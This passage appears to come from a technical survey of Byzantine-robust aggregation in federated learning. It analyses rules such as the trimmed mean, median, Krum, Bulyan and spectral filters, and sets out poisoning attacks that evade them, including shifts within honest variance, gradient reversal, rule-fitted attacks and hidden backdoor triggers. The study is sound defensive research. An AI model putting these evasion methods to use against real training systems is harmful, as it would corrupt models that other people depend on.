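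This model fits faults in memory or on the network, and large systems that split the weights among several servers, where an attacker might gain access to one server. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues divided a model among 20 servers and, on one of them, multiplied each received value by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. If that server handled 10,000 coordinates, about five values in every client's update would be false, but hardly any coordinate would have more than one false value among its 20 values. Only two rules withstood this attack: the coordinate-wise median and the related *mean around the median*, which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. The same two rules also withstood a second attack, which flipped bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates.

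The median did badly in a more conventional test, in which six of 20 clients sent the sum of all honest gradients multiplied by −10²⁰. Both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median converged to bad solutions, while Krum, Multi-Krum and the mean around the median did not. Xie and colleagues attribute the median's poor result to larger variance, but a steady bias seems at least as likely a cause. In each coordinate, the six false values are extreme and opposite in sign to the honest sum, which moves the median to between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, this is a shift of about 0.56σ against the direction of descent, and the median has the wrong sign wherever the true gradient is smaller than that. A trimmed mean with f = 6, which they did not test, would be off by about 0.65σ, because it would drop the six honest values at the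 opposite end as well as the six false ones, whereas the mean around the median drops only the false ones.

Xie and colleagues still recommend the coordinate-wise median for most applications because, they argue, attackers would rarely know all the honest gradients. But this attack requires little more than the sign of each gradient coordinate, which attackers could estimate from their own data.

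### The trimmed mean's constant

The constant given earlier for the trimmed mean, κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), comes from a 2023 proof by Allouah and colleagues that needs no assumption about distributions. With 100 clients and f = 10, κ is about 0.84, so the trimmed mean's distance from the honest average is at most √0.84 ≈ 0.92 times the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from that average. For the coordinate-wise median, κ is 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))², or about 5.1 for the same n and f.

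The proof for one coordinate runs as follows:

1. Suppose q malicious values survive the trimming. Then at most f − q of the f values dropped at the top are malicious, so at least q of them are honest. The same is true at the bottom.
2. Each surviving malicious value lies between an honest value dropped at the bottom and one dropped at the top. At least one of these is no closer to the honest average than the malicious value is. Every surviving malicious value can therefore be paired with a different dropped honest value that is at least as far out.
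3. The server's average differs from the honest one only because it includes at most f malicious values and leaves out at most 2f honest ones. By step 2, the squared distances of the included malicious values add up to no more than those of the honest values left out.
4. Combining these at most 3f deviations with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a squared error of at most 6f/(n − 2f)² times the sum of the honest squared distances, which is the stated κ times their mean.

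κ is the same for d coordinates as for one, because squared distances add up across coordinates on both sides of the inequality. The permitted error still increases with d, because it grows with the typical distance of honest updates from their average, which is √d·σ if the updates have a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate.

### Choosing how much to trim

The server has to choose the number c of values to drop at each end, usually without knowing f. The median avoids this choice.

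If c is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. In the ten-client example with a third attacker, where Multi-Krum returned 13.3, a server that trims two values at each end keeps one of the attackers' 100s and returns 17.5. If the attackers had sent a million, it would return about 167,000. The median is 1.05 in both cases. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses the trimmed mean as its main example of a rule whose error is unbounded once f exceeds the guess.

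A large c costs accuracy even when nobody attacks. If ten of 100 honest clients send 1 and the rest send 0, the average is 0.1. A server with c = 10 drops all ten 1s and returns 0, so the ten unusual clients have no influence. This is swamping, and the squared error is 0.11 times the honest spread. For any rule that can withstand c attackers when there are really f, Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that κ is at least c/(n − f − c). With 100 clients, these lower limits are:

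| Attackers the rule must withstand | κ is at least, with no attackers | κ is at least, with ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The trimmed mean reaches the lower limit exactly when there are no attackers. The median is comparable to the most cautious choice of c, with a constant of 0.96 for 100 honest clients.

Underestimating the malicious share can be catastrophic, while overestimating it somewhat does moderate harm, so a safety margin makes sense. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) recommends one after testing a trimmed mean with β = 0.30 against malicious shares of up to 35%. The trimmed mean's accuracy broke down as the share approached the trimming level. Plain averaging did just as well when the share was below about 20%, which suggests that the attack was weak. A stronger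 attack might require a larger margin.

Most studies avoid the problem by setting c to the true number of attackers. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) acknowledges this convention and follows it in its main experiments. It also reports that a defence built on the trimmed mean still worked with c = 30 when there were only 10 or 20 attackers. In another test, the server divided the clients into two clusters and set c to the size of the smaller one. This can work when malicious updates form a separate group. If they resemble honest updates, the smaller cluster may instead consist of honest clients with unusual data, in which case its size does not indicate the number of attackers.

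## A Little Is Enough: malicious updates that look honest

In most early tests of robust aggregation, the attackers didn't try to hide. They sent enormous vectors, or trained on wrong labels and ignored the aggregation rule. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage with values well within the normal spread of honest updates. This attack mimics inliers, as do the points on the edge of the sphere in Nelson and Joseph's 2006 analysis of an anomaly detector.

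### Shifting the mean by z standard deviations

The attack has three steps in each round:

1. Each of the f colluding clients trains honestly on its own data.
2. The colluders pool the resulting updates and calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each coordinate.
3. They all send the same vector, which has the value μ + zσ in each coordinate.

The attackers in "A Little Is Enough" need to know only their own updates, although the Byzantine threat model assumes they know every other client's too. If all clients' data come from the same distribution, the updates that the colluding clients would compute honestly are a representative sample of all clients' updates.

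The number z should be as large as possible without making the malicious value stand out. Baruch and colleagues choose it so that the malicious value becomes the median. For this, more than half of the values must be at or beyond μ + zσ, so the colluders need

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. If honest values follow a bell curve, a share Φ(z) of them lies below μ + zσ, and z is the largest number for which

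Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The condition becomes Φ(z) < 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

The formula is slightly wrong because it counts all n clients, but only the n − f honest ones can lie beyond the malicious value. Among 26 honest clients, about one will exceed 1.75σ, rather than two. One NeurIPS (2019) reviewer of the paper wrote the right-hand side as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which gives z = 1.43. The error weakens the attack only a little, since the median still lands among the highest honest values even if too few of them lie beyond the malicious one.

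### Ten clients, two of them sending 0.7

In the ten-client example, the honest values range from 0.7 to 1.3, with a mean of 1.0. Suppose the two malicious clients both send 0.7, which is 1.6 standard deviations below that mean and equal to the lowest honest value. The table compares this attack with a crude one in the same direction.

| Rule | Attackers send 0.7 | Attackers send −100 |
|---|---|---|
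| Mean | 0.94 | −19.2 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 0.86 | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean and both versions of Krum do worse than the plain average against the disguised values. The trimmed mean drops two of the three 0.7s, but it also drops the two highest values, 1.2 and 1.3, which are honest and would have balanced the remaining 0.7.

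Krum returns 0.8, which an honest client sent. The three 0.7s are close neighbours of 0.8 and lower its score to 0.12, while the score for 1.0 stays at 0.19. Multi-Krum keeps both attackers' values and discards the honest 1.2 and 1.3.

The median and the trimmed mean return the same values in both columns, so the disguise doesn't help the attackers against these two rules here. It matters against Krum and Multi-Krum, which discard −100 as an outlier.

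A similar calculation works for large groups. Suppose that 20% of the clients are malicious and that honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The systematic error in one coordinate is then:

| Rule | Attackers shift by 1σ | Attackers shift by 100σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20σ | 20σ |
| Median | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.31σ | 0.42σ |
| Mean of the n − 2f values closest to the median | 0.51σ | 0.19σ |
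| Krum | 1.00σ if it selects a malicious update | 0 |

The fourth rule is the one Baruch and colleagues tested under the name "trimmed mean". It closely resembles the mean around the median and also handles outliers well. But a value 1σ from the honest mean is close enough that the server keeps every malicious copy of it and drops honest values from the opposite side instead.

### Closer to the honest clients than they are to one another

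With many coordinates, Krum really does select the malicious update. As the section on Krum showed, two honest updates are typically √(2d)·σ apart. The malicious vector is an average plus a fixed shift, and contains hardly any noise of its own. Its distance from an honest update is about

√(d(1 + z²))·σ.

For z below 1, the malicious update is less than √(2d)·σ from each honest update, which is closer than the honest updates are to one another, so it looks more central than any of them. With a million coordinates and z = 0.5, it is about 1,118σ from each honest update, while the honest updates are 1,414σ from one another. In this case, a single malicious client is enough to make Krum select the malicious update.

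Several colluding clients can use a z above 1 because they send identical vectors, and the zero distance between these vectors lowers their scores. If 12 of 51 clients are malicious, each score covers 37 neighbours. A malicious update's neighbours are the 11 other malicious updates and 26 honest ones, so its score is 26(1 + z²)·dσ². An honest update scores about 74dσ² when z is above 1, so the malicious updates score lower as long as z is less than about 1.36.

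When z is below 1, the malicious update is also closer to the honest mean than a typical honest update is, at a distance of z√d·σ rather than √d·σ. By this measure, the malicious update is a better choice for Krum than a typical honest one. It still does harm because its shift has the same sign every round and adds up, as the chaff did in the Boiling Frog attack, whereas honest noise changes direction each round and largely cancels out.

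This is consistent with the robustness guarantees. With 20% malicious clients, the bound of Bareilles and colleagues allows Krum a squared error of up to 7.8 times the honest updates' mean squared distance from their average. A shift of 1σ causes a squared error equal to that mean squared distance, which is well below the bound.

### Experiments on digits and small photographs

Baruch and colleagues first measured how large a shift it takes to spoil a model. They shifted every client's update and combined the updates by plain averaging. They did this on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

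| Shift of every update | None | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR10 | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

CIFAR10 is the harder task, and Baruch and colleagues expected the clients' gradients to differ more on it, which would make σ larger relative to the gradient.

In the main CIFAR10 experiment, about 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every coordinate by 1σ. Accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 66% with Krum, and 52% with Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them coordinate by coordinate. These must be relative losses, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 points. Krum's loss corresponds to an accuracy of about 20%, almost the same as when every client shifted its update by 1σ. This would be expected if Krum selected a malicious update in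 nearly every round. The other losses follow the order of the errors calculated above, with averaging the least affected.

On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5σ, the order was the same. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum again selected the malicious update, although 1.5 exceeds the limit of 1.36. That limit is only approximate because real updates are less uniform than the calculation assumes.

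Both experiments used larger shifts than the formula for z recommends. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the formula gives 0.6, because 14 honest values would have to lie beyond the malicious one. The experiments therefore show that moderate shifts are harmful, but provide little evidence about whether the formula finds the best shift.

Plain averaging does not solve the problem, because one more attacker could ruin the average by sending an enormous vector. Baruch and colleagues suggest combining such a vector with malicious updates that look honest, for an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses.

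### Backdoors inside the permitted range

The same leeway lets attackers plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model misclassify inputs they choose while it works normally on everything else. The attackers start from the average of their honest models and train it on examples with the backdoor, with a penalty for moving any weight by more than zσ. They then clip every weight to the range μ ± zσ and send the result.

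In one test, the backdoor was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model assign the image to class 0. Of the 51 clients, 12 were malicious, and z was only 0.2. The table shows the share of marked images that the model assigned to class 0 and its accuracy on ordinary images.

| Rule | Marked, MNIST | Marked, CIFAR10 | Ordinary, MNIST | Ordinary, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
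| Mean | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost every time under the robust rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which an operator would hardly notice. Averaging diluted the backdoor, and on CIFAR10 it reduced the backdoor's success rate to chance level, about 10%, because that share of images belongs to class 0 anyway. But averaging's advantage depends on the attackers' settings. When they used z = 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, plain averaging produced a model with 95.6% accuracy on ordinary images and a backdoor that worked every time.

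### The objection about variance

The attack moves each coordinate by zσ, so the shift is proportional to the disagreement among honest clients. If each client computes its gradient on four times as many examples, both σ and the shift are halved. *A Little Is Enough* states in the abstract of its published version that the attack requires high variance between clients, and claims that the variance is high enough even on MNIST.

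One NeurIPS reviewer found that the paper did too little to support this. They summarised its message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work", and asked whether that was not a tautology. The objection is partly right, because Blanchard and colleagues had already conceded that Krum's guarantee lapses near a minimum. But they had not shown how much accuracy a model could lose there, and the paper's experiments show that an ordinary model can lose most of it.

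The other two reviewers raised stronger objections. One asked for a rule that predicts when the attack will break a given defence. This reviewer also pointed to DRACO, which has several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can detect false ones, and makes no assumption about the size of an attack. DRACO suits a data centre but not federated learning, where no two clients hold the same data. The third reviewer noticed that the paper didn't specify whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments used only their own data. If they used every client's data, the experiments would not support the claim that attackers need only their own.

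### Reversing the direction of descent

A month after Baruch and colleagues' paper, *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) presented a different attack on the median and Krum. Most guarantees limit the distance between the server's result F and the true gradient g. When g is short, even a small error can make the inner product ⟨g, F⟩ negative, so training moves in the wrong direction.

Their attackers send the mean of the honest updates multiplied by −ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks in a common form, in which every malicious client sends the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. This vector follows the standard deviations in one attack and is the negated honest mean in the other.

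The right ε depends on the aggregation rule. The median is vulnerable to large values. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. Krum would reject such large values as outliers, but it is vulnerable to small ones. In another of the paper's examples, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the value with the lowest score. The attackers score 0.0244 and the best honest client scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

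For the median, Xie and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed when n = 2f + 1 and every coordinate of g is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 25 clients, 12 of them attackers, this limit is 0.29σ. The proof covers any distribution. If honest values follow a bell curve, the limit rises to about 1.67σ, which is how far the lowest of 13 such values typically falls below their mean. The theorem for Krum is much more demanding, requiring more than 884 honest clients at ε = 0.1.

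In practice Krum failed with far fewer. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, and Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10. The median, with 12 malicious clients, failed at every positive ε they tried. At ε = 0, where the attackers sent zeros, training stalled. These are the largest numbers of attackers the two rules are supposed to tolerate, so the experiments don't show how well the attack would work with a more realistic share. Plain averaging would have withstood the attack with 11 attackers and ε = 0.1, because the average still points in the right direction and is about half as long as the honest one.

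Xie and colleagues also explain why earlier tests had missed these failures. The flipped labels that Yin and colleagues used probably produced malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancelled each other out. Blanchard and colleagues sent the reversed gradient, but scaled it up so much that Krum could easily reject it.

### Attacks fitted to one rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed an attack that, unlike these two, searches for the most damaging updates against a particular rule. In every round, the attackers work out how the model would change without an attack, then solve an optimisation problem to find the updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction under the server's rule. Against Krum, they start with a large step in that direction and halve it until Krum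 selects their update. This raised the error rate of a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum from 11% to 75%.

Fang and colleagues stress that this is compatible with the theorems of Yin and colleagues, which give only the order of the error and ignore constant factors. An error 100 times larger would still satisfy such a theorem, even though it would make the model much worse.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, found that halving stops too early, since it accepts the first step that works and not the largest. Their attackers fix a direction, such as the reversed mean or the vector of standard deviations, and then search back and forth for the most damaging step size. If they know the rule, they can test each step against it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two further attacks for when they do not:

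- *Min-Max* takes the largest step for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- *Min-Sum* takes the largest step for which the sum of squared distances to the honest updates is no greater than the largest such sum for an honest client.

The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR10 when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious. All the attackers knew the honest updates.

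| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fitted to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 12.6 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 15.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |

The fitted attack reduced accuracy under Krum to 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It also did well against the trimmed mean, where attackers have little reason to hide and can choose the step that moves the result furthest.

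Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the weaker results of the attack by Baruch and colleagues to its small shifts. The distance calculation supports this explanation. When honest updates are equally noisy, Min-Max and Min-Sum both allow a shift of about 1σ along the standard deviations, while the formula for z gives 0.47 for ten attackers among 50 clients. On a data set of shopping records, the attack by Baruch and colleagues raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%. This is possible because a slightly shifted average of many updates can be a better guide than the single noisy update that Krum would otherwise have chosen.

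The fitted attack is weaker when the server samples clients. When only ten of the 50 clients took part in each round, the trimmed mean lost 14 points instead of 46, because many rounds included few malicious clients.

These attacks maximise the damage of a single round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises this and argues that attackers should also keep their updates consistent across rounds. It applies the same criticism to the attack by Baruch and colleagues. This seems a little unfair, since that attack pushes every weight upwards in every round.

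### The same discovery in spam filtering

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, published three months before Baruch and colleagues' paper, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reached a similar conclusion about models trained in one place. Operators of such models often *sanitise* the data by removing anomalous examples before training. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the five sanitisation methods they tested, but they then designed attacks that could. Adding 3% poisoned examples raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

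They used two tricks, and both have counterparts in federated learning.

One attack works against detectors that score an example by its distance to its neighbours. A typical detector removes any point that is too far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker places six or more poisoned points in the same spot, each has at least five neighbours at distance zero, so the detector keeps them all, wherever that spot is. Colluding clients that send Krum identical updates exploit the same weakness, but Krum measures the distance to more neighbours, so their updates must also be fairly close to those of the honest clients.

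The other trick works against detectors that measure distance from the centre of the data. The attacker treats the detector's threshold as a constraint and looks for the most harmful points that satisfy it. Fang and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, similarly look for the most harmful update the server will accept.

*Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* reports that Steinhardt and others showed in 2017 that high-dimensional data give attackers more room to evade outlier removal. The paper argues that the *intrinsic* dimension is what matters, and this is low if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, however many coordinates each point has. If a server's honest updates vary in only a few directions, a shift of every coordinate in proportion to its standard deviation would tend to leave that surface and become visible.

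Koh and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than Baruch and colleagues do, one who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's procedure. But this attacker controls a much smaller share, 3% of the data compared with 20% of the clients.

### Inherited or rediscovered?

The reference lists suggest that Baruch and colleagues found the idea independently. They cite neither the paper by Koh and colleagues, which had only just appeared, nor ANTIDOTE, nor the work on dragging a detector's centre. They do cite a 2012 paper on poisoning classifiers by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, two of whom had worked on those anomaly detectors, but only as an example of data poisoning. They also cite the 2017 work by Steinhardt and others, but set it aside because it assumes that the server can see the training data. *Fall of Empires* cites none of the work on anomaly detectors.

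The work on spam filters is directly linked to the earlier work on traffic detectors. Koh and colleagues cite the 2009 ANTIDOTE paper, and one of their five detectors evaluates points by their residuals, as the traffic detectors did.

Defences were easier to adapt to federated learning than attacks. Fang and colleagues adapted two methods for cleaning training data. One was RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), which the Berkeley group behind ANTIDOTE had devised for a spam filter. It discards training examples that make the model worse. The adapted version tests each client update on a validation set that the server holds. The other, TRIM, removes the examples that the model fits worst. A loss-based defence worked against the attack tailored to the trimmed mean but not against the one tailored to Krum.

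Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then found a way around these defences. The server judges an update by comparing the result of a robust rule with and without it. If the malicious updates are enormous, the rule removes them either way, so leaving one out makes almost no difference and that update looks harmless. This is a form of masking caused by the robust rule itself. In their tests, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. That result seems to assume that the server averages the updates that pass. Fang and colleagues instead apply a robust rule to them, which should still remove enormous values.

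### The attacks against newer rules

The attack by Baruch and colleagues has become a standard test for new aggregation rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) used it on MNIST and CIFAR10 with 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. The honest clients held different mixtures of classes, which makes it easier for malicious updates to pass as unusual honest ones. The comparison included Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, Bulyan, the geometric median and several later methods.

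Their own rule, FedLAW, learns a weight for each client along with the model. In each round the server takes a trial step, collects the clients' losses and gradients at the new point, and shifts weight towards clients whose updates lower the overall loss. The server sets the smallest weights to zero and caps the others so that no single client can dominate. This requires two exchanges of messages per round instead of one.

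On CIFAR10, many of the rules still lost much of their accuracy to the 2019 attack, and FedLAW did about as well as the best of the others. Its learned weights helped more against flipped labels, a cruder attack. With 40% of the clients malicious, it reached an accuracy of 70.5%, more than eight points above the best competitor. Parsa and colleagues did not test Min-Max, Min-Sum or an attack fitted to FedLAW. An attacker targeting FedLAW could also misreport losses, because the server relies on the clients for them.

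## Bulyan and spectral filtering: the cost of many dimensions

A malicious update can lie close to the honest ones and still contain one wildly false value. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed this for Krum and other rules that measure distances between whole vectors. If honest updates have a spread of σ in each of d coordinates, two of them are typically √(2d)·σ apart. Suppose an attacker sends the average of the honest updates, which contains little noise, and adds γ to a single coordinate. The squared distance from this vector to an honest update is then about

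dσ² + γ².

This is smaller than the 2dσ² between two honest updates as long as γ is below √d·σ. In a model with a million weights, Krum would therefore accept an error of nearly 1,000σ in one weight, although an honest client would hardly ever be off by more than 5σ there. The attack by Baruch and colleagues moves the update the same total distance but spreads the change evenly, shifting every coordinate by about 1σ.

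El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault used this leeway to severely damage models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The convergence theorems for the attacked rules do not rule this out, because they only guarantee that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. A neural network's loss has many such points, and some of them correspond to useless models.

### Select whole updates, then trim each coordinate

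Their remedy, *Bulyan*, combines Krum with trimming:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected n − 2f of them.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

With 11 clients and f = 2, the server selects seven updates and averages three of their values in each coordinate. Selection limits how far a whole update can stray. Trimming then removes a value of 1,000σ from a coordinate where the other values lie within a few σ of one another.

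All f attackers may survive the selection, so most of the n − 2f selected updates must come from honest clients. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which also leaves at least three values to average. With 100 clients, Bulyan tolerates up to 24 attackers and Krum up to 48. With the ten clients in the earlier examples, Bulyan tolerates only one attacker.

Bulyan reduces the leeway in a single coordinate to the order of 1/√d times the length of the noise in a whole honest update, which is σ, the ordinary spread of one coordinate. In the experiments, training with Bulyan converged as if only the honest clients had taken part, although the clients had to use larger batches. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) introduced a faster version, multi-Bulyan, in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*. They prove that it trains at (n − f)/n times the speed of averaging, which is 90% with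 100 clients and f = 10.

But Bulyan limits the error in each coordinate separately, and errors of σ in a million coordinates still add up to a vector of length 1,000σ. The attack by Baruch and colleagues produces such errors. With 51 clients, Bulyan allows at most 12 attackers. Krum gives low scores to identical, slightly shifted updates, so all 12 malicious updates can end up among the 27 selected. If they shift a coordinate by 1σ and the 15 honest values follow a bell curve, the median of the 27 values is malicious about 70% of the time. In those cases, the three values that the server averages are malicious too. This would explain why Bulyan did worse than plain averaging in the experiments by Baruch and colleagues.

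### A million small errors

The coordinate-wise median has the same problem in a simpler form. A small share α of attackers can shift it by about ασ in a single coordinate, or 0.14σ for α = 0.1, and they can do this in every coordinate at once. Because squared errors add up across coordinates, the combined error is of order

α·√d·σ,

or 140σ for a million coordinates and α = 0.1. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) already blamed the coordinate-wise median for poor statistical rates in high dimensions.

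The geometric median does no better, as Diakonikolas and Kane point out, if the attackers all place their vectors in the same direction from the honest mean. Each malicious vector then pulls the median in that direction with full strength, while the honest vectors surround it at a distance of about √d·σ, so their pulls nearly cancel. The median has to move by about α/(1 − α)·√d·σ, or 111σ in this example, before the honest vectors pull back hard enough to balance the malicious ones.

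Discarding individual outliers doesn't solve this either, because a malicious vector shifted by σ in every coordinate is as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector, at 1,000σ. But the malicious vectors all deviate in the same direction, whereas the honest deviations are scattered across a million dimensions.

### The Tukey median

In 1975, John Tukey proposed an estimator that takes every direction into account. Projecting all the vectors onto a line turns them into ordinary numbers, which have a median. The *Tukey median* is a point that stays close to these one-dimensional medians in all directions at once. If 10% of the vectors are malicious, the median along any line moves by only about 0.14σ, even along the line where the attackers have gathered. With enough honest data from a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions, the Tukey median is therefore within order ασ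 of the true mean for any d.

There are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that checks a finite grid of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. If the grid had 2^d directions, a model with 100 weights would need about 10³⁰. Approximate methods existed, but they became less accurate as the dimension grew. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this tension between robustness and computing time as a long-standing source of consternation in the field.

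### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

In 2016, two groups independently found polynomial-time methods that lose little or no accuracy as the dimension d grows. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), the error bound does not depend on d. The bound in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, by Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), has an extra factor of order √log d, which is about 3.7 for a million dimensions, but their method covers more general distributions.

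Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed a *filter* that checks only the most suspicious direction at each step. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, set out the procedure that efficient methods of this kind share:

1. Give all vectors the same weight and compute their average.
2. Find the direction v along which the vectors vary most. This is the first direction that principal component analysis would return.
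3. If the variance along v is below a threshold, stop and return the average. The threshold is a multiple of the largest variance that honest vectors would have in any direction. Published versions use 9 or √20, which is about 4.5.
4. Otherwise, give each vector the score τᵢ = ⟨xᵢ − x̄, v⟩², its squared distance from the average along v. Remove the vectors with the highest scores, or multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, which reduces the most extreme vector's weight to zero.
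5. Compute the average again with the new weights and return to step 2.

The ten-client example has only one direction. When both attackers send 100, the average is 20.8, and the scores are 6,273 for each attacker and at most 404 for an honest client. The filter reduces the attackers' weights to zero and the honest clients' weights by about 6%, and the next average is 1.0. Masking does not work here because the inflated variance that hid both attackers from the three-standard-deviation test now triggers their removal.

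The filter can also remove honest vectors, but it removes more weight from malicious vectors than from honest ones. It acts only when the variance along v is several times what honest vectors would produce. Most of the total score then comes from malicious vectors, and each vector loses weight in proportion to its score.

ANTIDOTE stopped using variance because attackers could exploit it to tilt the directions that principal component analysis selects. The filter still uses variance and finds the attackers by the tilt they cause. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the underlying idea to work by Klivans, Long and Servedio in 2009, rather than to anomaly detectors. That work used spectral methods to find outliers when training a classifier on partly malicious data, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

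### Why attackers cannot move the average unseen

Suppose a share α of the vectors is malicious and moves the overall average by a distance D. Since the malicious vectors contribute only a share α of that average, their own average must be D/α from the honest one. The gap between the two groups adds

α(1 − α)(D/α)² = (1 − α)D²/α

to the variance along the line that connects them. With α = 0.1, moving the average by 100σ takes malicious vectors that are 1,000σ away on average, and it raises the variance along that line by 90,000σ². If there are many more honest vectors than coordinates, their variance along the same line is only about σ².

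The filter stops once no direction has a variance above kσ², where k is the multiple in the threshold. At that point,

D ≤ √(αk/(1 − α))·σ.

This is 0.7σ for k = √20 and exactly 1σ for k = 9, compared with 140σ for the coordinate-wise median. The complete guarantee is somewhat weaker because the filter also discards some honest vectors. The bound grows with √α, which is the best possible order if we assume only that the honest variance is limited in every direction. For bell-shaped data, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound nearly proportional to α.

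Malicious vectors that survive the filter may be indistinguishable from honest ones, but together they can no longer move the average far, so the argument does not require the server to identify every attacker.

### Why κ does not show the difference

The constants κ for the trimmed mean, the median and Krum don't depend on d, but they multiply the honest updates' total variance over all coordinates, dσ², which grows with d. With 100 clients, f = 10 and a million dimensions, the trimmed mean's error bound is about 920σ. The constant in the filter's bound instead multiplies the largest variance in any single direction, which is smaller than the total by a factor of d when the noise is the same in all directions.

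The lower bound κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) applies to every rule, but it does not rule out the filter's better result. The bound comes from an example in which some clients send 0 and others send 1. All the variation is in one direction, so the total variance equals the largest variance, and no rule can benefit from a gap between them. Even κ\*, the sharper constant of Bareilles and colleagues, is a worst case over all possible inputs, including this one.

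The filter's advantage therefore depends on how many directions the honest updates vary in. If clients differ mainly because some of them write in another language, much of the variation may lie in one direction, and the filter would gain little. It might also remove the minority's updates, because updates from honest clients who share an unusual trait point the same way, just as those from colluding attackers do. The server can avoid this by choosing a threshold that allows for the honest variation between language groups, but attackers can then hide in the same direction.

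### Fewer clients than coordinates

The calculation so far assumes many more vectors than coordinates. For an error of order ασ, Diakonikolas and Kane require on the order of d/α² vectors, or about 100 million for a million weights and α = 0.1. A server combines one update per client, so it typically has far fewer updates than the model has weights.

A small number of vectors in a high-dimensional space will have a large variance in some direction by chance. Suppose 90 of 100 clients are honest. Their updates span at most 89 directions around their average, and the total variance of 1,000,000σ² is spread over these directions, so at least one must have a variance of more than 11,000σ². The filter's threshold has to be above that, or the filter would remove honest clients even without an attack.

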